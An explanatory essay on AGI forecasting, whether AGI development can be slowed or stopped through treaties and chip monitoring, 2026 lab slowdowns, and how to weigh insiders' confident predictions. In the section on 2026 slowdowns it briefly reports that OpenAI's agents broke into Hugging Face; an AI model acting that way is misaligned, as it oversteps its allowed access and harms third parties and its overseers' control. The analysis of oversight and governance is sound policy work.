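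A track record is most reliable when someone collects predictions before anyone knows how they will turn out, as *2025 in AI predictions* does, and then scores all of them. It also helps if the scorer isn't the forecaster, because wanting to be right can sway the many small decisions about what counts as a correct prediction. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, evaluates his own 2021 essay. His AI Futures Project also produced the estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. Scoring one's own predictions can still be useful, especially when the original is public and specific enough for readers to check. Todd, for example, reported his own worst misses.

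### What a good short-range record implies about AGI

The evidence so far suggests that the people who predicted the last two years best can't also say when AGI will arrive, or at least that nobody can yet use short-term accuracy to identify who can. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute compared each person's accuracy on the short-term questions with their views on humanity's long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and accurate forecasters were no more likely than inaccurate ones to be worried about AI.

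The AI Digest survey had a similar result. Epoch AI compared respondents who expected machines to outdo people at everything by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group forecast higher test scores. The second group was slightly more accurate, but the difference was small and could easily be due to chance.

One reason is that people can agree about test scores but disagree about what they mean. Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, had a median date for AGI of around 2031 when Epoch AI compared his views with Ege Erdil's. Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, has argued that AGI is several decades away. An important disagreement between them is how much closer high test scores bring AI to doing real jobs. If both expect a model to score 40% on a test next year and it does, the result gives no reason to prefer either view.

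Results are more informative when the two sides predicted different outcomes. Many people who expected AGI to arrive late thought AI would struggle to produce original mathematics. They should now expect AGI sooner, or explain why mathematics was a special case. Similarly, someone who expected the models of 2026 to have replaced large numbers of office workers should now expect AGI later.

Short-range forecasters also have a trend to follow. They can predict next year's test scores well by extending a line, as the simple rule did in the tournament. There is no comparable line for AGI, because there is no agreed way to measure progress from today's models to a machine that can do most cognitive work. Todd's rule of thumb is also based on short-range predictions, about the next few months, and there is no good evidence that a leader who says ten years should be taken to mean ten to thirty.

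The tournament's next set of questions, due to be scored in 2030, will provide some better tests. One of them avoids having to define AGI by asking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that it exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and specialists 9%. If he does, both groups will score very badly, at 0.98 and 0.83.

Anthropic's forecast can be checked much sooner. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", Amodei's Nobel-level version of AGI, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research was sceptical in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, and knew of no other AI company with an official date. Amodei was less definite when he told the Council on Foreign Relations, also in March 2025, that it would take two years, three, or "maybe four", with 70% or 80% confidence.

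By December 2026 AI had clearly met that standard in mathematics, but not in most disciplines. If that is still true in the spring, Anthropic's official forecast will have been wrong, while Amodei's spoken forecast will have two years left.

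## Whether the development of AGI can be stopped

Even if Anthropic's forecast comes true in the spring, that won't show that AGI was unstoppable. The usual arguments for inevitability give strong reason to think that permanently preventing AGI would be extremely hard, but much weaker reason to think that its development can't be slowed. Even in the most developed version, people can delay a technology.

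"Stopping" AGI can mean slowing its development, pausing it until a set date or until developers meet some condition, or preventing it permanently. One company can slow down on its own within days. A worldwide pause requires rivals to check on one another, and permanent prevention requires those checks to work forever, even as governments change and computing gets cheaper.

People often treat an argument against permanent prevention as an argument against all three. Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts surveys, suspected that people who worry about AI risk do this. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she summed up their thinking as "if stalling AI can't be forever, then it's essentially zero time", though she admitted that this might be unfair. A ten-year delay would matter a great deal to anyone who thinks researchers could use the time to make AGI safe.

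### "Will be built" and "cannot be stopped"

An example with made-up numbers shows how a prediction differs from an inevitability claim. Suppose there is a 10% chance that governments make a serious attempt to stop AGI before 2050. If they don't, AGI arrives by then with a probability of 95%. If they do, the probability is 40%. The overall forecast is:

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5%

A forecaster with these beliefs could honestly call AGI very likely, mainly because governments probably won't try to stop it. If they did try, the chance of AGI would fall by more than half.

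A second forecaster might think any attempt to stop AGI would be useless, and put the probability of AGI at 89.5% whether or not governments try. The two forecasters would agree exactly about whether AGI will come but disagree completely about whether anyone can stop it. Asking them what they would expect if the United States and China signed a treaty to stop AGI would reveal this disagreement, but asking only for a date or a probability would not.

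The first forecaster's figure also depends on politics. If the chance of a serious attempt to stop AGI rose to 50%, the forecast would fall to 67.5% without any change in the technology. Anyone who claims AGI is unstoppable has to argue that even a serious attempt would fail, so the 40% should be close to 95%.

### The case for inevitability

The founders of Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate the whole economy, have made that argument at length. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but these only delay its arrival at the valley floor. (Erdil is the forecaster who expects AGI to take several decades, so a person can believe that AGI is inevitable without believing that it is near.)

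Their argument and others like it rest on four premises. No person or company is essential, because others are working on the same problem with the same tools. No company or country will stop while its rivals continue. The gains in wealth, medicine and military power are too large to give up. Knowledge spreads, and the computing power needed to use it gets cheaper every year. On these premises, a ban would have to work everywhere and permanently, because AGI has to be built only once.

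### Can anyone be replaced?

Barnett and colleagues support the first premise with evidence that several people often invent the same thing at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. AI seems to follow this pattern. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first existed in about 2020, and OpenAI trained it only two years later.

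This is good support for roon's remark that AGI would survive the deaths of half his colleagues. But Héroult's discovery shows only that Hall couldn't have prevented cheap aluminium by himself. It doesn't show whether Hall, Héroult and their two governments could have prevented it together.

The examples also include inventions that people did make. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but Grace points out that nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the inventions that separate civilisations arrived at independently. Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but not on carts.

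Both examples end with people adopting the technology, so they are evidence that adoption can be delayed, but not that a society can go without something useful forever. Drago objects that if inevitability is compatible with any delay, no evidence could count against it. This is a fair criticism of the theory, but it offers little help to someone who wants to prevent AGI permanently.

Frontier AI also has far fewer competitors than most technologies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Skilled people are scarce too. Drago cites reports that Meta offered one researcher $1 billion and was turned down. A government that wanted to slow AI would find it much easier to deal with a few very large companies than with thousands of small ones.

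Stopping just one of those companies would probably not achieve much. Epoch AI also finds that the frontier labs probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. If OpenAI closed, other companies could hire its staff and rent the chips they needed. The first premise is therefore probably true of any one company but false of all of them together.

### Will rivals hold back?

Insiders use the second premise most. The best estimates of how far behind the rivals are come from people who want to stop the race. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They think that if the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch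 up within a couple of years.

Those estimates are a good reason not to rely on one country's restraint. Whether two rivals would both hold back depends on what they think will happen if they don't. Grace describes a simple game between two sides, each deciding whether to build powerful AI. Building costs one unit. If either side builds, there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe that costs both of them ten. If there is no catastrophe, a side that built alone takes ten units from the other. The average results for one side are:

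| | The other side holds back | The other side builds |
|---|---|---|
| **This side holds back** | 0 | −10 |
| **This side builds** | −1 | −6 |

The decision whether to build AGI is not a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does best by doing what the other does. If both expect restraint, neither has a reason to build AGI, but if each expects the other to build it, they end up in a race that leaves both worse off than if both had held back.

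With these payoffs, a side should always build if the chance of catastrophe is below 45% and never build if it is above 90%. Grace made up these payoffs, and the loss from human extinction would surely be more than ten times the cost of an AI project. If a catastrophe means a loss of 100 units instead of ten, building alone stops being worthwhile once the risk passes about 8%. Grace wrote that the typical AI researcher surveyed put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5% to 10%, so researchers with fairly ordinary views could disagree about whether building alone is worthwhile.

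In practice, the outcome depends on what governments believe about the risk. A government that puts the risk at 1% will want to build AGI in every version of this game, and no treaty will last long if one party thinks like that. Scher and colleagues accept that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. They think leaders would change their minds if they understood the danger, but they offer little evidence for this.

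Even if two governments both preferred restraint, each would need to check that the other was keeping its word. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, calls training runs "far easier to conceal than missile silos". The equipment used for training has many ordinary uses, and a company that secretly continued while others paused could take the lead.

Large data centres are hard to hide from electricity companies and intelligence agencies because they use so much power. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the world's AI chips had as much computing power in January as 15 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and needed over ten gigawatts of electricity, about twice as much as New York City. That is roughly 670 watts per H100 equivalent, so a training run on 100,000 H100s would need about 67 megawatts, more than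 1% of the city's consumption.

A data centre that is training a forbidden model can look much like one that is answering customers' questions, so Scher and colleagues would put inspectors inside. Their proposed agreement would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in total, outside monitored sites. They hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will eventually replace some inspections, but engineers still have to develop these devices.

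Anthropic thinks such checks are possible in principle, and cites the treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union got rid of their intermediate-range nuclear missiles. But it warns that arms-control systems took decades to build, and that the world doesn't have that long this time. The second premise therefore holds for now, partly because nobody has built a system that would let rivals trust one another.

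### Are the gains too large to forgo?

Barnett and colleagues accept that countries have restricted nuclear power, but attribute this to the availability of coal and gas as substitutes. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, so many countries built them. They argue that AI is more like the weapons because it could raise productivity in almost every kind of work, and a country that refused it would quickly fall behind.

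Investors have already bet heavily on those gains. Axios reported in July that roughly 40% of the American stock market was tied to AI, and that a record one-third of the country's wealth was in the same shares. Politicians know that a sudden halt would hurt millions of people who have never worked in technology.

Drago's main objection is that the argument is circular. Barnett and colleagues can say that a technology's advantages were overwhelming if people developed it and too small if people didn't. To avoid this, they would need to state in advance how large an advantage makes a technology unstoppable. But AI would probably pass any reasonable threshold, so the objection weakens their general theory of history more than their claims about AI.

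A halt to AGI development would preserve some of AI's benefits. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would let people keep using existing models and let companies keep developing specialised systems such as self-driving cars. The world would give up only the extra benefits of more capable general AI. Those could be enormous, as Barnett and colleagues say, and could include cures that extend billions of lives. But a government that believed AGI might escape human control would have to weigh those benefits against the risk of total catastrophe.

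Drago also thinks people can change which technology is the most attractive. Governments subsidised renewable energy for years until it could compete with fossil fuels, and he wants investors to give the same early support to AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. This might change how AI affects jobs, but it seems unlikely to prevent AGI, because AI that is very good at helping researchers would also help them build AGI.

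### How far does knowledge spread?

Attempts to restrict knowledge have a poor record. Barnett and colleagues describe how Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but people smuggled the designs abroad. In the 1990s, the United States classified strong encryption as a munition, but the software spread over the internet and the policy collapsed within five years.

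Encryption ran on any computer, though, whereas frontier AI needs vast numbers of chips that very few companies can make. Atradius, a credit insurer, says the supply depends particularly on three companies: Nvidia in the United States, which leads in designing the chips; ASML in the Netherlands, which builds the machines that print their finest patterns; and TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures the most advanced ones. The Atlantic Council also highlights TSMC's outsize importance. Chip factories are much harder to copy than AI papers, because each one takes years and many billions of dollars to build. A few governments could therefore keep track of nearly all the new chips.

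Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find, and Scher and colleagues think inspectors would have to track those down too. They propose combining sales records, data on electricity use, spying, inspections and whistleblower reports.

This kind of control gets weaker as AI becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. They propose banning any training run that uses more than 10^24 operations. As a hypothetical example, if training an AGI took 10^27 operations today and efficiency kept improving at that rate, it would take 10^24 in just over six years, and a developer could then train one without breaking the limit.

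Small groups would also become more of a threat. By a rough calculation, 16 H100s would take about two years to train a model using 10^24 operations. After two more years of progress in efficiency, the same chips could train an equally capable model in under three months. They would draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as four or five electric ovens.

For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better ways of training AI. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, which makes monitoring it more practical than it sounds. But monitoring scientists' ideas is much harder than counting chips. A single idea can also suddenly lower the computing needed. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven, a gain that would normally take nearly two years.

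They concede that their agreement would create some risk of authoritarian abuse, because governments would monitor computers and researchers, but they think a race to superintelligence carries more. A permanent ban would require permanent monitoring, which would probably become more intrusive as the computers needed to build AGI got smaller. Controlling the chip supply could plausibly delay AGI for years. Preventing it permanently is much harder, and the inevitability argument is most convincing on this point.

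### How the belief can make itself true

If enough people think AGI is inevitable, they can make it more likely. In *An International Agreement*, Scher and colleagues note that Elon Musk has indicated he is taking part in the race because he believes it would happen without him. Musk also backed a 2023 call for a six-month halt, according to Dawn (2026). If the heads of three companies all reasoned as Musk does, each would build because the others would, and each could point to the other two as proof. None of them would be acting irrationally, even though all three might have preferred to stop together.

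The belief that AGI can't be stopped can also discourage the work that would make stopping it possible. A government that thinks a treaty is hopeless has no reason to pay for research on inspecting data centres. When somebody later proposes a treaty, critics can correctly object that nobody knows how to inspect them.

In the made-up example, fatalism might reduce the chance of a serious attempt from 10% to 2%. The overall forecast would then rise from 89.5% to 93.9%, although a serious attempt would be just as likely to succeed as before. People might take the higher forecast as further evidence that AGI is unstoppable, which would make an attempt even less likely.

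Drago thinks Mechanize has a practical reason to encourage the belief. Its essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers, and engineers with doubts may find it easier to take the job if they think someone else would do the work anyway. Drago adds that people who believed their cause was inevitable wouldn't need to do anything to bring it about. But someone can consistently try to speed up what they think is bound to happen, and Barnett and colleagues say openly that they want to hasten automation because they expect it to do a great deal of good.

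Changing people's beliefs would not by itself stop AGI development. If China's leaders were determined to build AGI whatever happened, American optimism about a treaty would not stop them. A government that wrongly expected its rival to hold back could lose its lead without preventing AGI. To avoid this, each side could promise to stop only if it can confirm that the others have stopped.

### Technologies that people have held back

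Restraint is more common than the inevitability argument implies. Grace lists a range of valuable technologies that countries have slowed or avoided out of concern for safety or ethics. Some of this caution meant giving up large potential benefits. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

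*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, describes many more cases. It argues that people underestimate how often restraint works because the weapons that states built are better known than those they considered and dropped. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases, though many need further study. Some may have more to do with engineering than with restraint. For instance, the essay attributes the decline of early electric cars to drivers who found petrol cars more masculine and wanted to go touring, but the batteries of the time were also poor.

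Four precedents come up most often in arguments about AI.

No country has pursued human cloning seriously, and Grace points out that this happened without explicit coordination between countries. Barnett and colleagues accept that this looks like a real counterexample to their theory, but reply that cloning would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage and has been feasible for only about a generation. This is a good reply as far as AI is concerned, because a cloned child takes twenty years to grow up, while a new AI model can earn billions of dollars in its first year.

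**Germline editing** means changing the genes of an embryo so that its descendants inherit the change. A scientist in China used a tool called CRISPR to edit the genes of babies, and went to prison for it. The case shows that China will sometimes punish its own scientists for going too far, and that a ban can remain in force after someone violates it. But gene editing affects one family at a time, whereas anyone who built AGI could copy it thousands of times in a day, so a ban on AGI would fail after far fewer violations, perhaps after only one.

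**Nuclear weapons.** Barnett and colleagues count nuclear weapons as a failure of restraint because many countries built them. Maas counts them partly as a success because states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 or so weapons programmes that they started or considered. They are measuring different things. Nobody prevented the first bomb, but treaties, pressure and changes of mind together greatly limited how many countries have one. AI most resembles nuclear weapons in needing a scarce material, since inspectors can track enriched uranium and might be able to track chips. The comparison is weakest for everyday uses, because hardly anyone needs enriched uranium at work, but hundreds of millions of people use AI chips without knowing it. If the first AGI is the main danger, limiting the number of countries that have one comes too late.

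Grace includes biological weapons in her list but wonders whether states gave them up because they weren't very useful. The 1972 treaty that banned them did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly ran an enormous programme for years. An AI treaty that relied on trust could easily fail in the same way, because AI laboratories, like biology laboratories, can do both harmless and forbidden work.

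Maas draws only limited conclusions from this history. States and companies have found it easier to abandon a technology when development was long, the payoff was uncertain, there was nothing to sell along the way, and a single institution was in charge. Almost none of this is true of AI, which several companies are building and which makes money at every stage. Public dislike of a technology has also made it easier to abandon. In August 2022, before ChatGPT, Maas thought public dislike of AI was weak, but it has probably grown since.

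The precedents are therefore strong evidence that people don't always build what they can, but only moderate evidence that they could hold back AGI, because none combines huge short-term profits, military value and easy copying. Nuclear weapons are the closest match on military value, and restraint began only after the first ones existed.

### Slowing down in 2026

During 2026 the leading companies moved from arguing about whether a slowdown was possible to trying small ones. In February, Anthropic first moved in the other direction by dropping its promise never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone".

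Anthropic's call in June for a way to pause was consistent with this, because it was conditional. Anthropic wrote that a pause by one company would only "change who the front-runner is", but said it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if the other developers at or near the frontier did so too, in a way that everyone could verify. Labs in several countries would have to stop on the same terms and agree in advance on what would start a pause, what would end it and who would judge.

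Sceptics noticed that Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public only days earlier. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, accused the big companies of jumping on a "hype train". Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also noted the timing. The promise committed Anthropic to little, since it would have to stop only if all its main rivals did too. But such promises can still be useful, because a joint pause can't begin until each company knows that the others would be willing.

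OpenAI then gave an example of a company stopping on its own. Axios reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. The pause was a response to a specific security failure, so it is only weak evidence of whether OpenAI would stop because of a more general worry.

Anthropic's delay in November was different because nothing had gone wrong. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei put off pretraining the company's next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect it from theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 staff were moving to safety work. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American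 companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company will presumably have better methods by the time the training run starts.

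Lifland expects more from another of Amodei's measures. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable models. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days, and would let a government agency extend the period. This slows the feedback loop at every turn, because each new model has to sit idle before it can help build the next. The AI Futures Project's median estimates are:

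| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures assume that companies apply the wait throughout the period of rapid progress. For the longer version, Lifland also generously assumed that the wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to an AI model. The estimates come from a forecasting model of AI progress that nobody can yet test, and its makers favour a much longer slowdown. The estimates are more useful for comparing the measures than for predicting dates.

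If Anthropic uses the six-week delay to make its next model much harder to steal, that could matter more than the delay itself. The decision is also direct evidence against the idea that competition leaves a company no choice. Anthropic accepted the cost even though it had sold shares to the public less than two weeks before announcing the delay.

Amodei's proposed law would go further than the voluntary steps by letting the government block a company from training a model, using it internally or releasing it if the risk to the public was unacceptable. He wants federal rules to set a minimum and leave states free to be stricter in most areas. Lifland supports the power to block models but expects officials to have trouble using it, because nobody yet knows how to measure the risks well. He would prefer a direct limit on how much computing power companies can use for AI research, which inspectors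 could check without agreeing on how dangerous a model is.

Amodei is also asking Congress to pass three export-control bills: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Mowshowitz (2026) supports them in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, though he hasn't read them in full. The bills are meant to preserve the American lead over China, but they would not require any company to use that lead to slow down.

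### The dispute over China

Most people in this debate agree that China matters but draw different conclusions. Amodei would slow development only as much as the American lead allows, use export controls to extend that lead, and seek cooperation on safety at the same time. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back.

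Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would have American companies resume only if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

Lifland's pause could use up some of the United States' lead without persuading China. Amodei's export controls might convince Chinese leaders that America wanted to win outright, which could make a later agreement harder to reach. Scher and colleagues try to avoid these problems by proposing an agreement that the two countries would control jointly from the start, with each free to check on the other independently.

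Grace pointed out in 2022 that the usual argument against slowing down can also be an argument for negotiating. If the United States would slow down but for its fear of China, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both countries do so. China's leaders have their own reasons to fear a machine that nobody can control, though Americans tend to discuss China as a fixed obstacle. Negotiators could find out fairly easily, by asking, whether those leaders fear it enough to agree.

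Amodei and Lifland disagree largely about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. Amodei believes good choices can make the risks very small, and in September he thought even a year or two more would help greatly. Lifland thinks the work needs many years. A 60-to-90-day waiting period delays the automation of office work by up to five months. That would just about fit within America's lead over China, if Scher and colleagues' estimate of six months still holds. A pause of several years would outlast the lead, so it would need China's agreement.

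## How much weight to give an insider's confident claim

Few readers can check the technical reasoning behind Amodei's or Lifland's view of how long safety work will take, so they have to decide how far a confident statement from someone who knows more should change their minds. They can do it in five steps:

1. Write down how likely the claim seems before taking the speaker's word into account.
2. Split the claim into parts, and give each part a date and a test.
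3. Ask whether the speaker's work could have taught them the answer to each part.
4. Estimate how much likelier the speaker would be to make the statement if it were true than if it were false, and adjust the starting figure to match.
5. Count other people's agreement as further evidence only to the extent that they reached their views separately.

People easily forget what they used to think, so it helps to write predictions down. Carlini urges his readers to publish predictions that could turn out false, so that they can later hold themselves to what they said.

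### When experience makes people good judges

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to settle when professionals' intuitions deserve trust. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan and found that it worked. Other researchers of his school had met nurses who could detect a dangerous infection in a newborn before blood tests showed it. Kahneman had started out assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, and still felt sure after the training school's statistics showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

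They expected to disagree but agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to give reliable warning signs, and people must have practiced in it for a long time with quick, clear feedback. A burning building usually gives some sign before it collapses, and a nurse soon learns whether a baby was ill.

An insider's confidence doesn't show that a claim is reliable. Kahneman and Klein say that people feel sure when their information fits together, even if it is poor, so flimsy, repetitive evidence can make them very sure.

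Claims about AI meet the conditions to very different degrees:

| Subject of the claim | Reliable signs to learn from | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| What models will do next year | Many, because test scores have followed trends | Within weeks or months, often as a score |
| When AGI will arrive | Few, because nobody has seen one arrive | None until it happens, and perhaps disputed then |
| Whether governments could stop it | Almost none | Rare, slow and sometimes misleading |

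People who train models are in something like the fire commander's position when they predict what models will be able to do next year. They guess how a training run will turn out and soon learn whether they were right. Outsiders can check these predictions too, a little later. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives the example of an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130. Predicting the eclipse takes expertise, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether the prediction was right.

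Dates for AGI are much harder. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, compared the task with what psychologists know about expert performance and found nearly every feature that makes experts do badly, above all the lack of feedback. They also separated "grind" from "insight". People can estimate roughly how long a large amount of hard work will take, but not when somebody will have a new idea. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, which an Anthropic mathematician finally proved with Claude in November 2026. When Armstrong and Sotala wrote, mathematicians seldom tried to guess when such problems would fall. An insider who says AGI is three years away therefore needs to show that only grind remains. (AI may be turning some insight into grind, since thousands of agents can try ideas all day, but so far mostly where a computer can check the answer.)

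Someone who is good at predicting next year's models can easily feel just as sure about 2035. Kahneman and Klein think most professional skill is patchy in this way. An auditor may be excellent with unpaid invoices and poor at spotting fraud, and neither the auditor nor the client can easily tell where the skill ends.

An insider's experience is worth very little on the politics of stopping AGI. Kahneman and Klein treat long-term political forecasting as close to impossible for anyone, and training models gives no practice at it. The little feedback available can also mislead. They retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, which infected them and made his hunches come true. Similarly, a company head who speeds up because he assumes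 rivals will never slow down will probably see them speed up in response. But the difficulty of forecasting and the misleading feedback are also reasons to doubt anyone who is certain that a treaty would work.

All of this applies to claims based on intuition. An insider's calculation is more useful to readers because they can dispute its assumptions.

### What Tetlock found about confident experts

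The psychologist Philip Tetlock began running forecasting tournaments for political experts in the 1980s. He told Knowledge at Wharton, in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that when the experts were 90% sure something would happen, it happened about 70% of the time. Forecasts like that have an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, the same score as answering 50% to everything. If the experts had said 70%, their knowledge would have earned them a score of 0.21, but their overconfidence cancelled that advantage.

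According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, knowing more about a subject raised experts' confidence more than their accuracy. How they thought made more difference than how much they knew. Tetlock calls people who explain everything by one big idea "hedgehogs", and people who combine many small ones "foxes". The foxes changed their minds more readily, remembered their mistakes better and made better forecasts.

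The public hears more from the hedgehogs. Tetlock describes a television producer choosing between an expert who predicts a coup in Saudi Arabia and one who lists reasons for and against and concludes that probably nothing will change. In a passage of his book that Stafforini reproduces in *quotes balance foxes and hedgehogs*, experts who argued "on the one hand, on the other" were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less in the limelight (0.28). Both correlations are modest, and Tetlock thinks the influence runs both ways, since overconfident experts may also seek attention. Still, people who encounter insiders mainly through viral posts are probably hearing from an unusually confident group.

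Tetlock studied politics, so his results don't justify lowering an insider's 90% to 70% on every subject. He also found that people tend to expect too much change in the short term, whereas forecasters of AI's abilities have lately expected too little. His results apply best to insiders' claims about governments, rivals and the 2030s.

Readers can also borrow Klein's premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and everyone spends two minutes writing down why. People think of more objections when they take the failure as certain. An interviewer could ask an insider to imagine that it is 2036 and nobody has built AGI, then to explain what happened. An insider who can't think of a reason probably hasn't considered why AGI might not arrive by then.

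### How far one statement should move a reader

The likelihood ratio is the chance that someone would make a statement if it were true, divided by the chance that they would make it if it were false. To update a starting belief, a reader converts it to odds and multiplies by this ratio.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will automate AI research by 2028, which is odds of 30 to 70. An insider then says that it will. If she would say so 80% of the time when it was true and 20% of the time when it was false, her claim multiplies the odds by 80/20, or 4. The new odds are 120 to 70, which is a probability of 120/190, or about 63%.

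Now suppose that she owns shares in her company, and that her colleagues would think her odd if she disagreed. She might say it 91% of the time if it were true and 70% of the time if it were false. The ratio falls to 1.3, and the reader's estimate should rise only from 30% to 36%. She needn't be lying, but her incentives make her likely to say it whether or not it's true, so the reader learns little from hearing it.

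Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole difference, since the companies may have chosen more promising drugs. But a reader who knew only a study's sponsor should have given far more weight to an unfavourable conclusion from a company than to a favourable one. Similarly, OpenAI's report that its agents failed 75% of one kind of complex coding task deserves more trust than an equally precise claim of success would.

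Selection can weaken a statement as evidence even more than incentives do. Suppose a company has 500 employees, each of whom would post a certain claim with a probability of 4% if it were true and 1% if it were false. If a reader picks one employee at random and finds that she has posted it, the likelihood ratio is 4. But a reader who hears only that somebody at the company posted it learns almost nothing. If the employees decide independently, the chance that at least one would post it is over 99% even if the claim is false. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.007, so a reader who thought the claim was 30% likely would still think it was about 30% likely.

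Selection of this kind affects dates for AGI. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suspected that people who thought AI was imminent were likelier to publish a prediction. The data that Armstrong and Sotala used are consistent with a related effect, in which people who expect AGI soon choose to work on it. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% among other AI researchers. These figures come from a reanalysis in Grace (2016), *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, and the numbers behind them are very small. (Grace was correcting the paper's best-known result, that experts and non-experts made similar predictions. It rested on a misread spreadsheet column, as Armstrong and Sotala agreed.)

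A statement against the speaker's interest has a higher ratio, because few people would make it if they thought it false. So does a personal sacrifice, such as Coxon's resignation two months before his shares vested. But a sacrifice can only remove doubts about sincerity, not about judgement. If someone's judgement on a question is right 60% of the time, even a sincere statement has a ratio of only 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5. If their judgement is no better than chance, the ratio is 1 however much they give up.

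*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* counts investment as a useful signal because investors have "skin in the game". But a data centre can pay for itself by running AI well short of AGI, so spending billions on data centres is better evidence that investors expect useful AI than that they expect AGI.

### Why a thousand voices may count as three

When a second insider agrees with the first, the reader can multiply by another ratio, but that ratio has to take into account what the first insider said. Goldman considers a guru's follower who believes whatever the guru believes. The follower is 100% likely to agree whether the claim is true or false, so the second ratio is 1. The ratio is also 1 for someone who copies her boss only 80% of the time, if she is equally likely to copy him whether he is right or wrong.

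*When experts disagree* (2006) disputes that Goldman's principle holds in general. The principle may fail, for instance, if people choose well whom to follow. Engineers who back the colleague with the best record give outsiders some evidence about that colleague, even if they add no evidence of their own about AI.

Most insiders are neither blind followers nor fully independent, and a simple formula covers the ground between. Suppose n people estimate the same quantity with equal accuracy, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of r. Their average is then as precise as the average of this many independent estimates:

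n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

If r is 0, everyone counts in full. If r is 1, they all make the same mistake and count as one person.

The copy of *Pacing the Frontier* that akrolsmir made on its first day has 1,134 signatories. Imagine that each had also given a date for AGI:

| Assumed correlation | 1,134 people count as |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,134 |
| 0.01 | 92 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 |
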